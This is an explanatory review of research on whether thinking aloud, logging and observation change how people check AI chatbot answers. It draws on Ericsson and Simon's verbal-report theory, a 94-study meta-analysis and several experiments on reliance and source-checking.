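# How Think-Aloud, Logging and Observation Affect the Checking of AI Output

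## What reactivity is and how checking is measured

Reactivity is a change in behavior or performance caused by measuring it. Psychologists have debated reactivity in people who solve problems aloud since at least 1980, and it is now relevant to newer research on how carefully people check AI output. Much of this checking is quick and silent, so researchers ask people to talk, rate their confidence, share their screens or wear sensors. Any of these requests may alter the checking.

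In a typical session, a participant reads a chatbot's answer about whether traction helps low back pain and has to decide whether the answer is right. A researcher listens over a video call while the participant says what she is thinking, and a program records each click. She opens a link, skims it, remarks that the publisher looks respectable and accepts the answer. If she had been alone, she might have opened no link, or she might have read the page properly because she did not have to talk at the same time.

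### Checking, reliance and detection

Verification, or checking, is what a person does to find out whether an AI output is correct, such as opening a source, running a test or redoing a calculation. Reliance is how often a person adopts the AI's answer. Overreliance is adopting the answer when it is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines it as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The detection rate is the share of AI errors that a participant finds, out of those the researcher planted or knew about.

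Skepticism, verification and reliance do not always occur together. A person can open three sources and still adopt a wrong answer, or reject an answer on a hunch without checking anything. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) therefore sorts experiments by which of the three they measured.

The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people about it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported that they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. Logs suggest less checking. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the rates at which people hovered over or clicked the references in AI answers stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT's users had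 the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The two results need not conflict, since people describe their habits in a survey, while a log covers only one session.

The effects a researcher sees can also depend on the measure. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) combined interaction logs with participants' reports while varying how the interface displayed the model's uncertainty. With one display, participants reported searching the internet on about 40% of trials where the AI was correct and 51% where it was wrong. With another, they clicked links on about 12% of trials where the AI was correct and 20% where it was wrong. A researcher who had only the click log would have missed the difference in reported searches.

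Logs are also poor evidence of why people do or don't check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* attributes the low click rates to users finding the answers plausible enough. That may be right, but people may equally not click because they already know the answer or don't care about it. Think-aloud is meant to reveal these reasons.

### Speech as a record of thinking

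Process tracing means recording the steps a person takes to reach an answer, through speech, clicks, gaze, keystrokes or screen video. In concurrent think-aloud, people speak their thoughts while they do a task, without being asked to explain them. A retrospective report is an account they give after the task, sometimes prompted by a replay of their screen or eye movements. In directed verbalization, people speak in response to requests for reasons, explanations or particular kinds of information.

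Ericsson and Simon (1980) drew the line between think-aloud and directed verbalization in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They classed verbal reports by how much mental work comes between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1, a person voices a thought that is already in words. At Level 2, she must first put a thought, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, she must filter her thoughts or produce new ones; their example is a driver who must report every traffic hazard she perceives. Requests for motives and reasons also belong to Level 3, because people often do not have their reasons in mind while they act. By this standard, "please keep talking" is a mild request, but "what do you think of that source?" may start an evaluation that the participant would otherwise have skipped.

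### Reactivity and veridicality

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) distinguishes two ways in which a verbal protocol, the record of what a person says about her thinking, can mislead. It is reactive if talking changes or prolongs the thinking. It is nonveridical if it does not match the thinking that took place, because the person either leaves thoughts out or reports thoughts she never had.

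Suppose the participant with the back-pain question would have accepted the answer at once if she were alone, but opens the link only because someone is listening. If she describes everything accurately, her report is veridical even though the study caused her to check. She could also check exactly as she would alone but report it falsely, for example by saying afterwards that she compared several sources when she had glanced at one.

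Researchers can detect a false report by comparing it with a second record, such as clicks or gaze. This does not detect reactivity, because a click log records altered behavior as accurately as natural behavior. Detecting reactivity requires a silent control group, which does the same task without the verbal report. Russo and colleagues gave reactivity priority because they saw little point in asking whether a report is accurate once speaking has changed what is being reported. They also conceded that the usual comparison can miss reactivity, since accuracy and response time may stay the same while the underlying process changes.

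### Reactivity as a difference

Let Y be one outcome, such as the number of sources that a person opens. The reactivity of a measuring instrument for that outcome is

R = E[Y with the instrument] − E[Y without it]

where E stands for the average over people and tasks. Nobody can observe both terms cleanly for the same person and the same AI answer, because someone who has checked the answer once already knows what she found. Researchers therefore assign people at random to the instrument or to the control, and the difference between the group averages estimates R.

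What R measures depends on the control group. If the silent participants also share their screens with a researcher on the line, R measures only the effect of thinking aloud. It cannot detect an observer effect, a change in behavior caused by knowing one is watched or studied, because both groups are watched.

R also depends on the outcome measured, and it can be positive for one outcome and negative for another. In an invented example, a participant judges 100 yes-or-no answers from an AI, 80 of which are right. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as detecting the error.

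| Outcome | Alone | With the instrument | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers adopted (reliance) | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, out of 20 (detection) | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Correct final answers (accuracy) | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| Sources opened (checks) | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Minutes spent (time) | 100 | 160 | +60 |

The instrument makes this participant check more and catch four more errors, yet her accuracy falls, because her suspicion also leads her to reject six right answers that she would have adopted alone. The general relation for yes-or-no questions is short. If p is the share of AI answers that are right, then

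R for accuracy = p × (change in adoption of right answers) − (1 − p) × (change in adoption of wrong answers)

and R for reliance is the same expression with a plus sign in the middle. Accuracy therefore depends on how good the AI is. Keep the participant's adoption rates as they are in the table, but let the AI be right only half the time, and R for accuracy moves from −2 points to about +6. An experiment with an error-prone AI can thus show that an instrument improves accuracy when the same change in behavior would reduce accuracy with a better system.

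Real experiments also show that thinking aloud can affect one outcome without affecting another. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared people who thought aloud with people whose information search was recorded by a computer. It found that thinking aloud affected the time taken but not the amount or pattern of information acquired, or the accuracy of judgments. R for accuracy can also change sign between tasks. When Russo and colleagues' participants thought aloud, they chose better between gambles but added numbers less accurately.

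### Two studies of people checking AI answers aloud

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used think-aloud to find out what makes people rely on an answer, then tested the possible factors in a larger experiment. In June 2024 they held individual Zoom sessions with 16 people, who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. Participants could send unlimited messages and open any source ChatGPT supplied, but could not search the web themselves. They then repeated the three tasks with example prompts to try, including a request for supporting sources.

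Reliance was high. In the first round, ChatGPT's opening answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they still agreed in 9. The transcripts helped to explain why. Participants treated an explanation as a sign of quality and a contradiction as a warning. One noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car and exchanged three more rounds of messages with it to resolve the discrepancy. A log would have shown the extra messages, but it was the participant's spoken comments that linked them to the contradiction.

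In their second study, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 people online, who worked without an interviewer and did not think aloud. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with the help of prewritten responses from a fictitious model, Theta, which was right half the time. Half the responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources. The researchers recorded whether the participant's answer matched Theta's (their measure of reliance), whether the answer was correct, whether the participant clicked a source, and how long the question took. When a response had no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source.

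Kim and colleagues noticed that people clicked sources 63.8% of the time in the think-aloud study and 25.8% of the time in the online study, and they cite this gap when they warn that a think-aloud set-up can change behavior. The gap is suggestive, but it is not an estimate of R, because neither study had a silent control and the two differed in other ways. The higher figure corresponds to 30 checks in the 47 cases where ChatGPT supplied sources, and 30 of those 47 cases came from the second round, after participants had seen prompts that ask for sources. People who have just requested a source have an obvious reason to open it. The online participants received their links without asking, in a shorter and lower-paid session, and half of the think-aloud participants had technical knowledge of language models. The online study also used instruments that could affect behavior, since it asked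 for a confidence rating and two ratings of Theta's response on every question.

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave people more freedom to check. Their 22 participants answered four health questions, including the one about traction, with a web search engine on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and cited no sources unless asked. Participants thought aloud over Zoom while the researchers recorded their voices and screens. Before and after each search, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence.

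In the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, participants' speech revealed checking that leaves little trace in a click log. Participants compared new information with what they already knew in 22 of the 88 search sessions, and judged a page by its publisher or origin in 43. The researchers also heard why people did not check. One participant said that the chatbot gave no source and that he could not verify its answer, then said he would "trust 100%" what it wrote. In the 17 sessions where people used only the chatbot, the researchers found one instance of a verification tactic.

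In this study, using at least one verification tactic was almost uncorrelated with answering correctly (0.03). In contrast, Kim and colleagues' online participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked a source and 49.2% when they did not. Theta's sources were mostly accurate and relevant, which may account for the difference. An instrument that prompts extra checks may therefore improve accuracy in one setting and leave it unchanged in another.

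Five participants showed no verification tactics, and three of these five also had the fewest recorded tactics of any sort. They may have done little or just said little about what they did. The method may also have caused reactivity. Mayerhofer and colleagues describe their participants as explaining their actions, which goes beyond plain think-aloud, and in one published excerpt the researcher asks a participant whether he regards a certain website as a poor source. Such a question can draw attention to source quality for the rest of the session. All 22 participants thought aloud, so there was no silent control here either. The nearest comparison is an earlier study by Bink and colleagues, in which 65% of answers to the same questions were correct, against 61.4% here, but that study had different participants, who used an ordinary search engine.

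Researchers disagree about which part of such a session, if any, changes the checking. Ericsson and Simon argue that simply thinking aloud does not, because people only say what they already have in mind. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies supports them on accuracy. Russo and colleagues hold that the effect depends on the task, and that researchers cannot yet use theory to predict which tasks will be unaffected. A third view is that questions and ratings change the checking, because they call for reasons and judgments that a person might never have formed otherwise. A fourth is that being watched causes the change, so a participant who stayed silent with a researcher on the line would also check differently.

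## The case that thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged

This case is based on a theory of how people speak while they work and on experiments with silent control groups. Ericsson and Simon proposed the theory in 1980 and expanded it in the book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). Many psychologists at the time dismissed verbal reports as introspection but accepted a participant's spoken "yes" or "no" as data. Ericsson and Simon replied that researchers need a theory of how people produce any spoken response, much as a physicist who weighs objects needs a theory of the balance.

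### What people can say without extra thought

In this theory, short-term memory holds what a person is attending to and has room for only a few familiar items, perhaps four. Long-term memory is much larger but slower to search. People can directly report only what is in short-term memory, so thinking aloud can reveal only the thoughts they attend to.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will hold the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory, and she can say it. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer, so she has no intermediate step to report. As practice makes a task automatic, its steps stop passing through short-term memory, so the person works faster and has less to say. The same limit applies to quick checks of AI output. A participant may recognize a familiar publisher in a tenth of a second and be unable to report how she did it.

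This picture explains why the three levels of verbalization should have different effects. According to Ericsson and Simon, at Level 1, where the thought is already in words, saying "315" adds no load to short-term memory, so the next thought arises from the same contents as it would in silence. Level 1 speech should therefore not change the course or speed of thinking.

At Level 2, putting an image or other nonverbal thought into words takes time and some mental capacity, so the task may slow down. But the words describe something the person was already attending to and give her no new information to act on. If the task becomes demanding, Ericsson and Simon expect her to leave some thoughts unspoken and carry on with the task.

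Level 3 requests can bring in new information. If a researcher asks why a participant trusts a web page, she may have to search her memory or look at the page again. Whatever she finds enters short-term memory, where it can displace other thoughts and prompt new ones. If she then notices that the page has no named author and decides to look for a second source, the question has changed the course of the task.

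The same question can have different effects on different people. A professional fact-checker who always considers who wrote a page can answer a question about its author with little extra thought, while a novice might begin to evaluate the page only when asked. This makes the theory harder to test. Ericsson and Simon suggest that researchers can use the amount of disruption as a clue to what people were thinking about. But researchers could then explain away any unwelcome result by deciding afterwards that the participants must have been doing Level 3 work. For a fair test, they have to classify the instructions before anyone sees the results.

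Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, explained why Level 3 speech mostly improves performance. A critic had argued that putting thoughts into speech develops them further, and Ericsson and Simon agreed that this happens when people explain themselves to a listener. Speakers then have to spell out their thoughts, check whether they are making sense and correct themselves. They also tend to choose more orderly and rigorous strategies, because these are easier to explain.

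People who are simply thinking aloud speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. Ericsson and Simon give the example of a person who multiplies 24 by 36 and says things like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". A transcript full of complete, well-ordered sentences may therefore be a sign that the participant was explaining their work to the researcher.

### The recommended instructions

Researchers who follow this method try to stop participants from explaining their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon recommend telling people to concentrate on the task and just say their thoughts aloud, then giving them simple warm-up tasks. The practice is necessary because many people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves.

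Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, copied the instructions from the 1993 edition of *Protocol Analysis* and used nearly the same warm-up tasks. Participants multiplied 11 by 12, counted the windows in a friend's home and named 20 animals. The window question gives practice at Level 2, since most people will picture the house before they can count the windows.

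Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) wrote the think-aloud instructions for *Tell Us What You Really Think* with Ericsson's advice. They asked participants to talk constantly, without planning or explaining, and to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". If participants fell silent for a few seconds, the researcher reminded them to say their thoughts aloud.

Many studies described as think-aloud are looser than this. Hertzum and Holmegaard point out that usability testers, who watch people try out websites and other products, typically also ask about feelings, opinions and reasons. So do some researchers who study AI users, including Mayerhofer and colleagues in their health-question study. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that such questions can change what people do, so evidence that plain think-aloud is harmless does not cover these studies.

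### Early comparisons with silent groups

Karpf's 1973 experiment, which Ericsson and Simon describe in their original paper, was one of the better-controlled early tests. Karpf showed people pairs of letters that varied in features such as size, color and border shape, and asked them to work out which single feature distinguished the correct letter. After 10 preliminary problems, which Karpf used to match the groups, 40 people thought aloud on 15 problems while 20 others worked silently. Everyone then solved five more problems in silence. Karpf found no reliable difference in the number of problems solved in either phase, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer. The theory predicts this result for pictures that are easy to put into words.

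The evidence on Level 1 was more limited. Dansereau and Gregg found no reliable difference in speed between doing mental multiplication aloud and doing it silently, but they tested only one person.

Because people can reach the same answer by different routes, some researchers also compared the steps. Newell and Simon compared attempted proofs from seven people who solved logic problems aloud and 64 people who had worked silently in another team's study. Both groups tried much the same approaches, about equally often. Comparing steps gives better evidence about the thinking itself than comparing scores, although the think-aloud group was small and the two sets of data came from different laboratories.

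In Ericsson's own experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud reached the same subgoals as silent participants but made more moves on the first several problems, as if they were planning less. Speech may not have been the cause, because the silent participants sat alone and typed their moves into a computer, while the others told an experimenter which tile to move. If talking did lead people to act sooner and plan less, extra clicks in a think-aloud study of AI checking might reflect less thought.

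Asking for reasons had a clearer effect. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Participants who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves during training, and they later solved a harder version faster and in fewer moves. Wilder and Harvey asked some participants to state their reasons silently to themselves. These participants also needed fewer moves than a control group, and they did as well as those who spoke. Apparently, looking for reasons changed performance whether or not people said them aloud.

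### The meta-analysis of 94 studies

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study included a matching silent control group. It expressed the effect on performance as a correlation, r, which is zero if the groups do equally well and negative if those who speak do worse.

The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = −.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This held when Fox and colleagues controlled for other factors, including whether the task was mainly visual. That control matters because visual tasks call for Level 2 speech, where critics have most reason to expect interference. However, participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than silent controls. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

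People who gave explanations performed better, which makes the result for think-aloud more convincing. If these studies had been too insensitive to detect any effect of speech, they would probably have missed this improvement too. Some caution is still needed because Ericsson helped write both the theory and this test of it, and the contrast depends on how the team sorted the studies into types.

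Hertzum and Holmegaard count 47 studies, with 1,995 participants, that tested think-aloud and 27 studies, with 875 participants, that tested speech that included explanation. The think-aloud result did not differ between the 12 studies that set time limits and the 35 that did not.

An r of −.03 is small. If half of all participants succeed at a task and the two groups are the same size, it corresponds to success rates of 48.5% with think-aloud and 51.5% in silence. If the data came from a single sample of 1,995 people, the standard error of r would be about 1/√1,992, or .022, which gives a 95% range of roughly −.07 to +.01. The true range is probably wider because the results come from many different tasks. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of several percentage points.

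Research on checking usually gives too little attention to the extra time that thinking aloud takes. Russo and colleagues regarded longer response times as seldom important, because few theories of thinking predict response times precisely for tasks longer than a few seconds. But researchers often want to know how long people spend on an AI answer. The extra time could also reduce checking, since a participant with an hour to judge 20 answers may open fewer sources if talking uses up part of the hour.

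The 12 studies with time limits are only partly reassuring, because Fox and colleagues took the result to mean that participants had enough time. Hertzum and Holmegaard tried a tighter limit. Their 32 participants, half of whom thought aloud, played a code-breaking game similar to Mastermind, and in half the games they had only 25 seconds for each guess. Thinking aloud had no greater effect with the limit than without it. But with 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also found that the effect of thinking aloud on performance depended on how they interrupted the game.

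### What an average near zero leaves open

The average effect of think-aloud can be near zero because the effect is always small, or because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If the effect were +.20 in half of all studies and −.20 in the other half, the average would be zero even though performance changed in every study. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes one exception to the overall result, an experiment in which older adults gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a reasoning test when they thought aloud, while younger adults did not. A researcher who relies on the average therefore has to argue that checking AI output resembles the tasks on which think-aloud made little difference.

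The meta-analysis also concerns performance, and accuracy can stay the same while checking changes a great deal. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Thinking aloud makes people more suspicious, so they adopt 5 percentage points fewer of its right answers and 20 points fewer of its wrong ones. By the formula for accuracy in the previous section, the change is

0.8 × (−5) − 0.2 × (−20) = 0.

Accuracy is unchanged, but the detection rate has risen by 20 points and overall reliance has fallen by 8. Researchers who compared only the number of correct final answers would conclude that thinking aloud had no effect.

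### Does speaking make people more reflective?

Byrd and colleagues came closer to this question with a test of reflection. One of its ten questions is what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. The right answer is second, but many people think of first. The other nine questions also have a tempting wrong answer. To avoid it, people usually have to doubt their first thought, as they must when a chatbot gives a plausible but wrong answer.

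Byrd and colleagues recruited 99 people on a university campus and randomly assigned 47 to think aloud and 52 to a control group. Everyone worked in front of a researcher, so the comparison separates the effect of thinking aloud from the effect of being observed. The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct answers or tempting wrong answers they gave.

The paper reports 201 participants in all, but the other 102 took part in an online study in which everyone thought aloud, so their results can't show whether thinking aloud changes performance. With groups of 47 and 52, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. The researchers had planned for 100 participants but stopped at 99 when the pandemic closed the campus.

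In the campus study's recordings, raters found signs of reflection in 80.2% of the correct answers, for example when someone said "first", stopped and corrected herself. They found none in 71.5% of the tempting wrong answers. But silent participants left no such recordings, so the researchers could compare the two groups' answers but not how often each group reconsidered.

After each question, everyone had to say whether the tempting answer had crossed their mind. This could have alerted silent participants to the traps and made them as careful as those who spoke. Scores fell slightly over the ten questions in both groups, which suggests that the reminders did little to help, although fatigue could have hidden a benefit.

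These puzzles are also limited as evidence about AI checking, because everything a participant needs is in the question and a moment's thought is enough to find the mistake. Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about back pain may have to find a source and read it. Thinking aloud might not change how willing she is to doubt the claim, but it could still affect whether she looks for a source and reads it.

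### A larger experiment with few silent participants

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Participants played the Game of 24 online, using basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. They had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group. Software prompted think-aloud participants to speak more if they had been too quiet over the previous 20 seconds.

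On the same problems, the think-aloud group found the solution in 49% of trials and the control group in 53% (p = .067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7 (p = .008). The difference in accuracy falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, so it is weak evidence that thinking aloud reduces accuracy and does not show that accuracy was unchanged. A fall from 53% to 49% is equivalent to an r of about −.04, close to the average that Fox and colleagues found.

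The experiment is less precise than its size suggests because the control group worked on only three of the 20 problem sets. The researchers had assigned 32 people to think aloud on each set, so the comparison on matching problems involves at most 96 people who thought aloud and 60 who did not. If each trial counts as an independent observation, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with think-aloud to about 1 point higher. Even with an unlimited number of people thinking aloud, the control group's 600 trials would leave a margin of about 4 points in either direction, as large as the difference itself.

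Wurgaft and colleagues also excluded trials in which people in the think-aloud group said nothing relevant to the task, 1,240 of the 6,400 they collected. They had no equivalent way to filter the control group. This would make the think-aloud group look better than it was if the excluded trials came mostly from people who were not trying, but worse if they came from people who saw the answer too quickly to say much.

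Slower work may explain part of any real loss, because the three-minute limit made some slow solutions count as failures. This would fit the claim that speech slows people down without changing how they think. The reminders to keep talking could also have taken up time.

To see whether speaking changed the thinking itself, the researchers tested whether the same problems were hard for both groups. If speaking had led people to search in a very different way, some problems should have become easier and others harder. Problem difficulty correlated at .79 between the think-aloud and control groups and at .83 between two halves of the think-aloud group, a difference that was not significant (p = .74). This comparison would not detect a change that affected all problems equally, so it cannot rule out that people became slightly more careful or more distracted throughout.

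## The case that the effect depends on the task

Russo and colleagues concluded from their 1989 experiment that thinking aloud helps with some tasks and hurts with others, so researchers who want to use it have to test it on their own task against a silent control.

Russo and colleagues began with 14 earlier experiments that had used acceptable think-aloud instructions. Seven of these were designed mainly to test the method, and in four of the seven, people who thought aloud took longer or solved fewer problems in a fixed time. The other seven experiments found no effect, but they typically had fewer participants and problems, and some recorded only accuracy or only time. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers who found an effect had tended not to publish it.

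### Four tasks with opposite results

In their own experiment, 24 students each came to five two-hour sessions. They spent the first practicing the reporting methods on a number puzzle. In each of the other four, a student solved 45 problems of one type, using a different method each time. For example, she might choose between gambles in silence one day, solve anagrams while thinking aloud the next, and in the other two sessions work silently but report her thoughts after each problem. The researchers rotated the pairings of method and task to compare the methods on every task.

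They chose two tasks that should be safe according to Ericsson and Simon's theory and two that might not be. In one of the risky tasks, Raven's matrices, people look at a grid of figures and pick the one that completes the pattern, so they have to turn pictures into words before they can speak. In the other, they add three three-digit numbers in their heads, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory. The table compares thinking aloud with working silently. Times are for correctly solved problems.

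| Task | Expected from the theory | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff | Safe | +.20 | 33.8 to 41.2 seconds (+22%) |
| Anagrams | Safe | Not significant | 14.2 to 20.4 seconds (+44%) |
| Raven's matrices | At risk | Not significant | 35.8 to 38.4 seconds (+7%, not significant) |
| Mental addition | At risk | −.14 | 14.8 to 15.9 seconds (+7%, not significant) |

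The theory was right about the risk from memory load in the addition task. But the gambling task, which was supposed to be safe, showed the largest change in accuracy. Raven's matrices, whose safety was in doubt, was the only task with no significant change in either accuracy or time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly across all four tasks combined. If the two non-significant effects were exactly zero, the average effect would be (.20 − .14 + 0 + 0) / 4 = +.015. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that thinking aloud is harmless, even though it changed accuracy by 20 percentage points on one task and by 14 in the opposite direction on another.

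The experiment was small, however. For each task, accuracy was compared between six students who thought aloud and six others who worked silently. If thinking aloud had no effect on any task, and the four tests were independent with a 5% false-positive rate, two or more significant results would occur only about 1.4% of the time. That calculation assumes the tests are valid, but the analysis adjusted for how well each student did overall and not for a student being unusually good at one task. Two or three strong mental calculators among the six who thought aloud could have produced much of the gain on the gambles.

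### Does extra effort explain the gamble result?

One of the problems was a choice between a .32 chance of winning $6.90 and a .54 chance of winning $4.30. The expected payoffs are about $2.21 and $2.32, so the second gamble is better, and someone who picks the larger prize gets it wrong. Multiplying both pairs mentally is tedious, and people often take shortcuts.

Russo and colleagues suggest that people who think aloud expect others to hear their mistakes and therefore choose a slower, more accurate method. They cite Tetlock and Kim, who found that people used more complex reasoning and predicted others' personalities more accurately when they were publicly accountable. Extra effort should raise both accuracy and time, and the gambles were the only task on which thinking aloud significantly raised both. But Russo and colleagues call the explanation speculative, and they mention that hearing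 the partial results spoken may have helped people remember them.

The students who reported their thoughts afterwards provide a partial test of these explanations. They solved each problem in silence, but their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as that of students who thought aloud. Hearing their own voices cannot explain this, but expecting to account for their answers might. Expecting to report could also harm performance if people try to memorize their steps to have something to say, a possibility Russo and colleagues raise.

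The longer times are weak evidence of greater effort, because talking itself takes time. Students who thought aloud also spent 44% longer on anagrams, without a significant gain in accuracy. Researchers could instead look at what people did with the time, for example whether their eyes moved between each probability and its payoff. Russo and colleagues recorded eye movements throughout but used them only to enforce a rule in the addition task.

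If effort explains the effect, that is a problem for studies of checking. These studies measure whether people open sources, which is also a tedious step that people can skip. Thinking aloud could change whether they skip it without changing their final choices. In an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti that Russo and colleagues cite, thinking aloud did not change which product people chose, but it led them to compare products more by attribute and less by brand.

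Russo and colleagues add that silent work in a laboratory may not be the natural baseline, because some people solving everyday problems may be as motivated as participants who think aloud. If so, the silent group would be the less realistic one, but the difference between the groups would still be an effect of the method.

Asking for reports afterwards instead has its own problems. When students saw only their answers as a reminder, their reports on Raven's matrices contained 74% fewer statements than the think-aloud transcripts. When they saw the addition problems again, they reported more early steps than students who spoke while adding (5.2 per problem compared with 3.6), which suggests they were partly reconstructing what they must have done.

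### The same task can affect people differently

Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, tested younger and older adults on Raven's matrices and other tasks. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by 0.73 standard deviations, which is the gain of about 11 IQ points that Double and Birney describe (IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15). It had no effect on the other tasks.

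The researchers then repeated the experiment with 30 older adults, whose average age was 73, using Raven's matrices and three other tasks. Again, only the scores on Raven's matrices improved, this time by 0.92 standard deviations. If half of the 30 thought aloud, the 95% range for that estimate is roughly 0.2 to 1.7, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But scores on Raven's matrices improved in both experiments while scores on the other tasks did not, which makes a chance result less likely.

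The students in Russo and colleagues' experiment showed no significant change on Raven's matrices, so calling even a single task reactive or non-reactive may be misleading without saying who is doing it. The effect may differ between people because many rules could explain a pattern, and speaking may help some people search through them more systematically, which younger adults may already do in silence. A silent control group of students would then be a poor guide to how thinking aloud affects retired people who check health advice from a chatbot.

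### Graphs and faces

In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) chose a task on which they thought speech should do little harm. The graph stays in view, so the reader has little to remember, and its contents are easy to put into words. Sixty psychology students had unlimited time to interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level.

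Fifteen students thought aloud with an experimenter present, and 15 studied each graph silently before saying what it meant. Ali and Peebles added two groups to test other explanations for why the silent students did better. Students in one group thought aloud with no experimenter present, in case the experimenter's presence had hindered the first group. Students in the other thought aloud and then summarized the graph, in case having to give a summary was the only reason for the difference.

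The silent group interpreted the most graphs correctly. Ali and Peebles ranked all 60 students by score, with higher ranks for better scores. The silent group's average rank was 40.8, compared with 24.6 for thinking aloud with the experimenter present, 27.0 for thinking aloud alone and 29.6 for thinking aloud with a summary. A typical mistake was to describe nitrogen and plant density but leave out the yield.

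Ali and Peebles regard this as definitive evidence that speaking impaired performance, which is too strong a claim for groups of 15. Their follow-up tests are also hard to interpret. Silent students differed significantly from those who thought aloud with the experimenter (p = .005). Ali and Peebles also write that silent students did not differ significantly from the two additional groups (p = .713 and .595). Given the large gaps in average rank, those p-values more plausibly come from comparing the additional groups with the students who thought aloud in the ordinary way. If so, the ranks suggest that neither the experimenter nor the lack of a summary caused the poorer performance, but the direct comparisons that would settle this are missing.

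Other researchers have looked for harm in tasks that rely on knowledge people find hard to describe. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognizing it later. They called this verbal overshadowing and proposed that describing a face draws attention to easily named details, such as a big nose, at the expense of an overall impression. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks studied insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing the problem in a new way, without steps they could report.

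Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, replied that the participants in the face experiments did more than think aloud. The researchers had told them to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for five minutes. On this view, the harm comes from being told to give a particular kind of description, much as it does from being asked for reasons.

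That is a good reply for faces, but it does not cover every experiment with non-verbal material. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty asked people to verbalize while they solved verbal and spatial problems. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that those who spoke solved fewer of the spatial problems than a control group but did as well on the verbal ones, and they treat this as evidence against the claim that putting non-verbal thoughts into words does not harm performance. The 2011 meta-analysis found no such pattern when it compared visual tasks with others, so the disagreement remains. It matters more for someone judging whether a photograph is AI-generated than for someone reading a chatbot's answer.

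### Reading in a second language

Most checking of AI answers involves reading. Researchers who study language learning use think-aloud to find out what learners notice in a text, so they have tested how it affects reading. Leow and Morgan-Short found in 2004 that thinking aloud did not affect how well beginners understood a text or picked up a grammatical form from it.

Bowles and Leow (2005), in *Reactivity and Type of Verbal Report in SLA Research Methodology* (SLA is second language acquisition), extended the test to advanced learners of Spanish. One group spoke their thoughts while reading, a second also commented on the language itself, and a control group did neither. Neither speaking group differed significantly from the control group in comprehension or in later use of the target structure in writing, but both took longer. Those who commented on the language understood the text less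 well than those who only spoke their thoughts.

These results suggest that people can think aloud while reading an AI answer and still understand it. But they do not show whether thinking aloud makes readers more skeptical. A learner has no reason to doubt a textbook passage, and a reader can understand every sentence of a chatbot's answer without wondering whether it is true.

Some readers feel that reporting makes them more careful. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, ten second-language readers who gave verbal reports during a task described how this had affected them. Four noticed no effect, five mentioned benefits and one mentioned only drawbacks. Some said that reporting made them think twice or rely less on intuition. Three said it slowed them down. They had no silent session on the same texts for comparison, so their impressions are a reason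 to run an experiment but not evidence of what it would find.

### Using software and websites

Using software is closer to checking AI output because people have to click around to find what they need. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's code-breaking experiment, thinking aloud had no significant overall effect on the share of codes solved, the time taken or the workload participants reported after each game.

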